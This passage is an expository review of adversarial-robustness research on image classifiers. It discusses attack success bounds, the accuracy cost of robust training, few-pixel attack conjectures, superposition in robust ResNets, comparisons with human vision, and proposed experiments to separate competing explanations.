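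These tests count any wrong label as a success for the attacker. An attack that can't produce any wrong label within the limit can't produce a chosen one either, so the tests also bound how often targeted attacks can succeed. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner reached the hardest of the nine wrong classes with a mean L2 change of 0.51. On the best network in the second row, AutoAttack found no wrong class within 0.5 for 87% of the images. The nearness of every class therefore depends on the network, not just on the CIFAR-10 images, at least at this distance.

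The volume bound allows this result once the classes are slightly concentrated. If a class were spread evenly over the cube, at most 15% of its images could be safe from an L2 change of 0.5. For 87% to be safe, the class's density must somewhere reach at least six times that of an even spread, and the estimated densities of real classes are many orders of magnitude higher.

Failed attacks suggest that an image is safe but don't prove it, and stronger attacks have lowered some networks' scores. The second and fourth rows of the table are for networks with an added component called MeanSparse. On CIFAR-10 with the 8-level limit, better attacks cut the score of one such network from 75.28% to 73.10%. Some other defences failed almost completely. A proof is more reliable evidence, and the leaderboard includes a small network with 32.24% provable robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels. This means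 that for nearly a third of the test images, no attack within that limit can produce a wrong label, whether or not the attacker chose that label. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

Making a network robust generally lowers its accuracy. Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The gap is not fixed, since the average accuracy of new robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, and one was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. The comparison somewhat understates the gap on ImageNet, because the ordinary networks used an older training recipe.

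The loss of accuracy on unmodified inputs that comes with robust training doesn't help to choose between the explanations that predict training can improve robustness, because each can account for it. On the feature view, a robust network gives up useful patterns. On the dimpled manifold model, its boundary has to bend more sharply, and on the superposition account, it can store fewer features.

### Few-pixel attacks on robust networks

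In 2019, Shamir and colleagues conjectured that adversarial training would not remove targeted attacks that change only a few values. In their analysis, the number of values an attacker must change depends on the number of classes and on the network being piecewise linear, and adversarial training changes neither. The original attacks might stop working, but the attacker should find new ones that change the same number of values.

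They name two defences that might escape the conjecture. One adds random noise to the input, so the attacker doesn't know the exact starting point. The other is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. A median filter is continuous and piecewise linear, although they argue that such filters are usually discontinuous. It may still help, because once an altered pixel is brighter than the median of its neighbourhood, brightening it further has no effect, so the attacker's equations will often have no solution.

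Shamir and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained network. Their conjecture may be true even if such networks are hard to attack in practice, because it allows pixel values outside the range from black to white. If training makes each pixel ten times less influential, an attacker who can use any pixel value can change the same pixels ten times as much, but one who has to produce a valid image needs to change more pixels.

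The closest evidence concerns the L1 norm, which limits the total change to an image but lets an attacker concentrate it on a few values. The large networks in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* were trained only against small changes to every value, but they beat the previous best L1 result for networks trained in this way by about 13 percentage points. So training against one kind of change can protect against a more concentrated kind. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) runs tests on a network trained directly against L1 changes, which labels 87% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. None of this refutes the conjecture, because an L1 limit also restricts how much each pixel can change.

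### What a targeted attack on a robust network changes

Most of the targeted results of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues come from adversarially trained networks, so adversarial training had not put any target class out of reach. It does seem to change what the attack looks like. In the dimpled manifold model, Shamir and colleagues suppose that the boundary lies at a distance ε from each image and that the attack moves the image by 2ε, well past the boundary. To label these attacked images correctly too, a network needs dimples about 2ε deeper than before, but the boundary along the manifold hardly moves.

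In the example of the sheet in the cube, training can change the direction of an attack. Suppose the score changes at a rate of 5 along the sheet and 20 vertically, so that the boundary is 0.05 below a red cluster. The direction of steepest change is almost vertical, with 24% of its length along the sheet. If training deepens the dimple to 0.15, the vertical rate falls to 6.7, and 60% of the direction's length lies along the sheet. Since changes along the manifold alter what a picture shows, an attack on a robust network should make the picture partly resemble the target class. Shamir and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Tsipras and others that found this resemblance, using large changes and robust networks.

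The feature view predicts the same resemblance for a different reason. If a network has learned to ignore fragile patterns, only something like wings or a beak can move it to "bird". Shamir and colleagues point out that on the feature view, a robust network has learned something essentially different from an ordinary one, while in their model it has learned much the same boundary with deeper dimples. The robust-features experiment of Ilyas and colleagues favours the feature view, because the new network became more robust through ordinary training, with no attacked images to deepen its dimples.

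### Superposition in robust ResNets

Gorton and Lewis give an intuitive reason why adversarial training should reduce superposition. Ordinary training keeps the average interference between features low, which is easy when few features are present at once. Adversarial training has to keep interference low even in the worst case, when an input activates many overlapping features together. In their toy models, the features that remained after adversarial training overlapped in patterns very similar to those in the ordinarily trained models.

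Gorton and Lewis then looked for the same effect in four ResNet18s trained on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and the others against L2 changes of up to 1, 3 and 5 respectively. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so they measured how well sparse autoencoders could rebuild its activations. With 8, 16 or 32 active features allowed, the autoencoders were more accurate on more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that those networks have less superposition, because crowded features should be harder to separate.

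They could think of no other way for robust training to lower the error, but there is at least one. If the activations of a robust network vary in fewer directions, a few features will capture them better whether or not those features overlap. Comparing the result with a simpler method of compression would help to rule this out. (The paper also lists layer widths of 256 to 2,048, which are those of a ResNet-50, so it isn't entirely clear which networks the autoencoders examined.)

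Even if robust networks have less superposition, this may be a side effect of dropping fragile features. A network that drops them has fewer features to store, as in Elimadi's toy models, so the feature view also predicts less superposition.

### People as a comparison

Human vision shows that a classifier of photographs can withstand changes that fool ordinary networks, but it doesn't show that people are immune to somewhat larger targeted changes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in which images optimised to control robust networks also influenced people. It also describes earlier work with small pictures designed so that a robust network and an ordinary one would classify them differently. People's answers tended to match the robust network's.

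So robust networks share something with human vision that ordinary networks lack, but Reznik and colleagues doubt that the two have class boundaries in the same places. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of them disagreed, with one labeling a picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Ten people chose between the two labels for each picture. The networks matched people's choices in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases, which is about chance, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice in 85.0% to 86.8%.

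The design makes the first result look worse than it is. The two networks give opposite answers on each picture, so exactly one of them agrees with any given person, and the average across all four networks has to be about 50%. No network stood out by agreeing with people more often than the others did. The results for 17 other robust networks that were not used to create the pictures are more informative. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

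The experiment shows that a network can resist small changes and still have class boundaries that differ from people's. An attack on such a network may therefore add recognisable parts of the target class without convincing a person. The experiment doesn't measure how much an image must change before people see a chosen class, because its pictures were not small changes to photographs.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

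A variation on the resolution study could separate the effect of dimension from the effect of image detail. Researchers would adversarially train networks on the 400 × 400 photographs and on copies blurred until they contain no more detail than the 64 × 64 versions, so both sets of inputs would have the same number of values. If targeted attacks on the blurred photographs need as little change per value as attacks on the sharp ones, dimension is the likely cause. If they need about as much change per value as attacks on the 64 × 64 pictures, the cause is the extra detail.

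The separation that Pal and colleagues require is hard to measure for a whole class, but one can measure it for a set of photographs by finding the distance between the closest pair from different classes. A classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest photograph in the set resists any change shorter than half that distance, at least on those photographs. If this distance is much longer than the changes that fool a trained network, the images don't force the vulnerability. The network might still fail on new photographs, so the test should include images not used in training.

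To test the conjecture about few-pixel attacks, one could train robust networks on the same photographs with 10, 100 and 1,000 labels and count the pixels that a targeted attack must change in each, once with valid pixel values and once without limits. The superposition explanation still needs an experiment that reduces the overlap between features in a real network without training it on attacked images. If this made the network harder to steer, it would be much better evidence than the autoencoder errors.

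The dimpled manifold model predicts that adversarial training increases the distance to the decision boundary a great deal off the manifold and hardly at all along it. Researchers could test this with the attacks already used in the paper that proposed the model. If both distances grow, adversarial training has done more than deepen the dimples.
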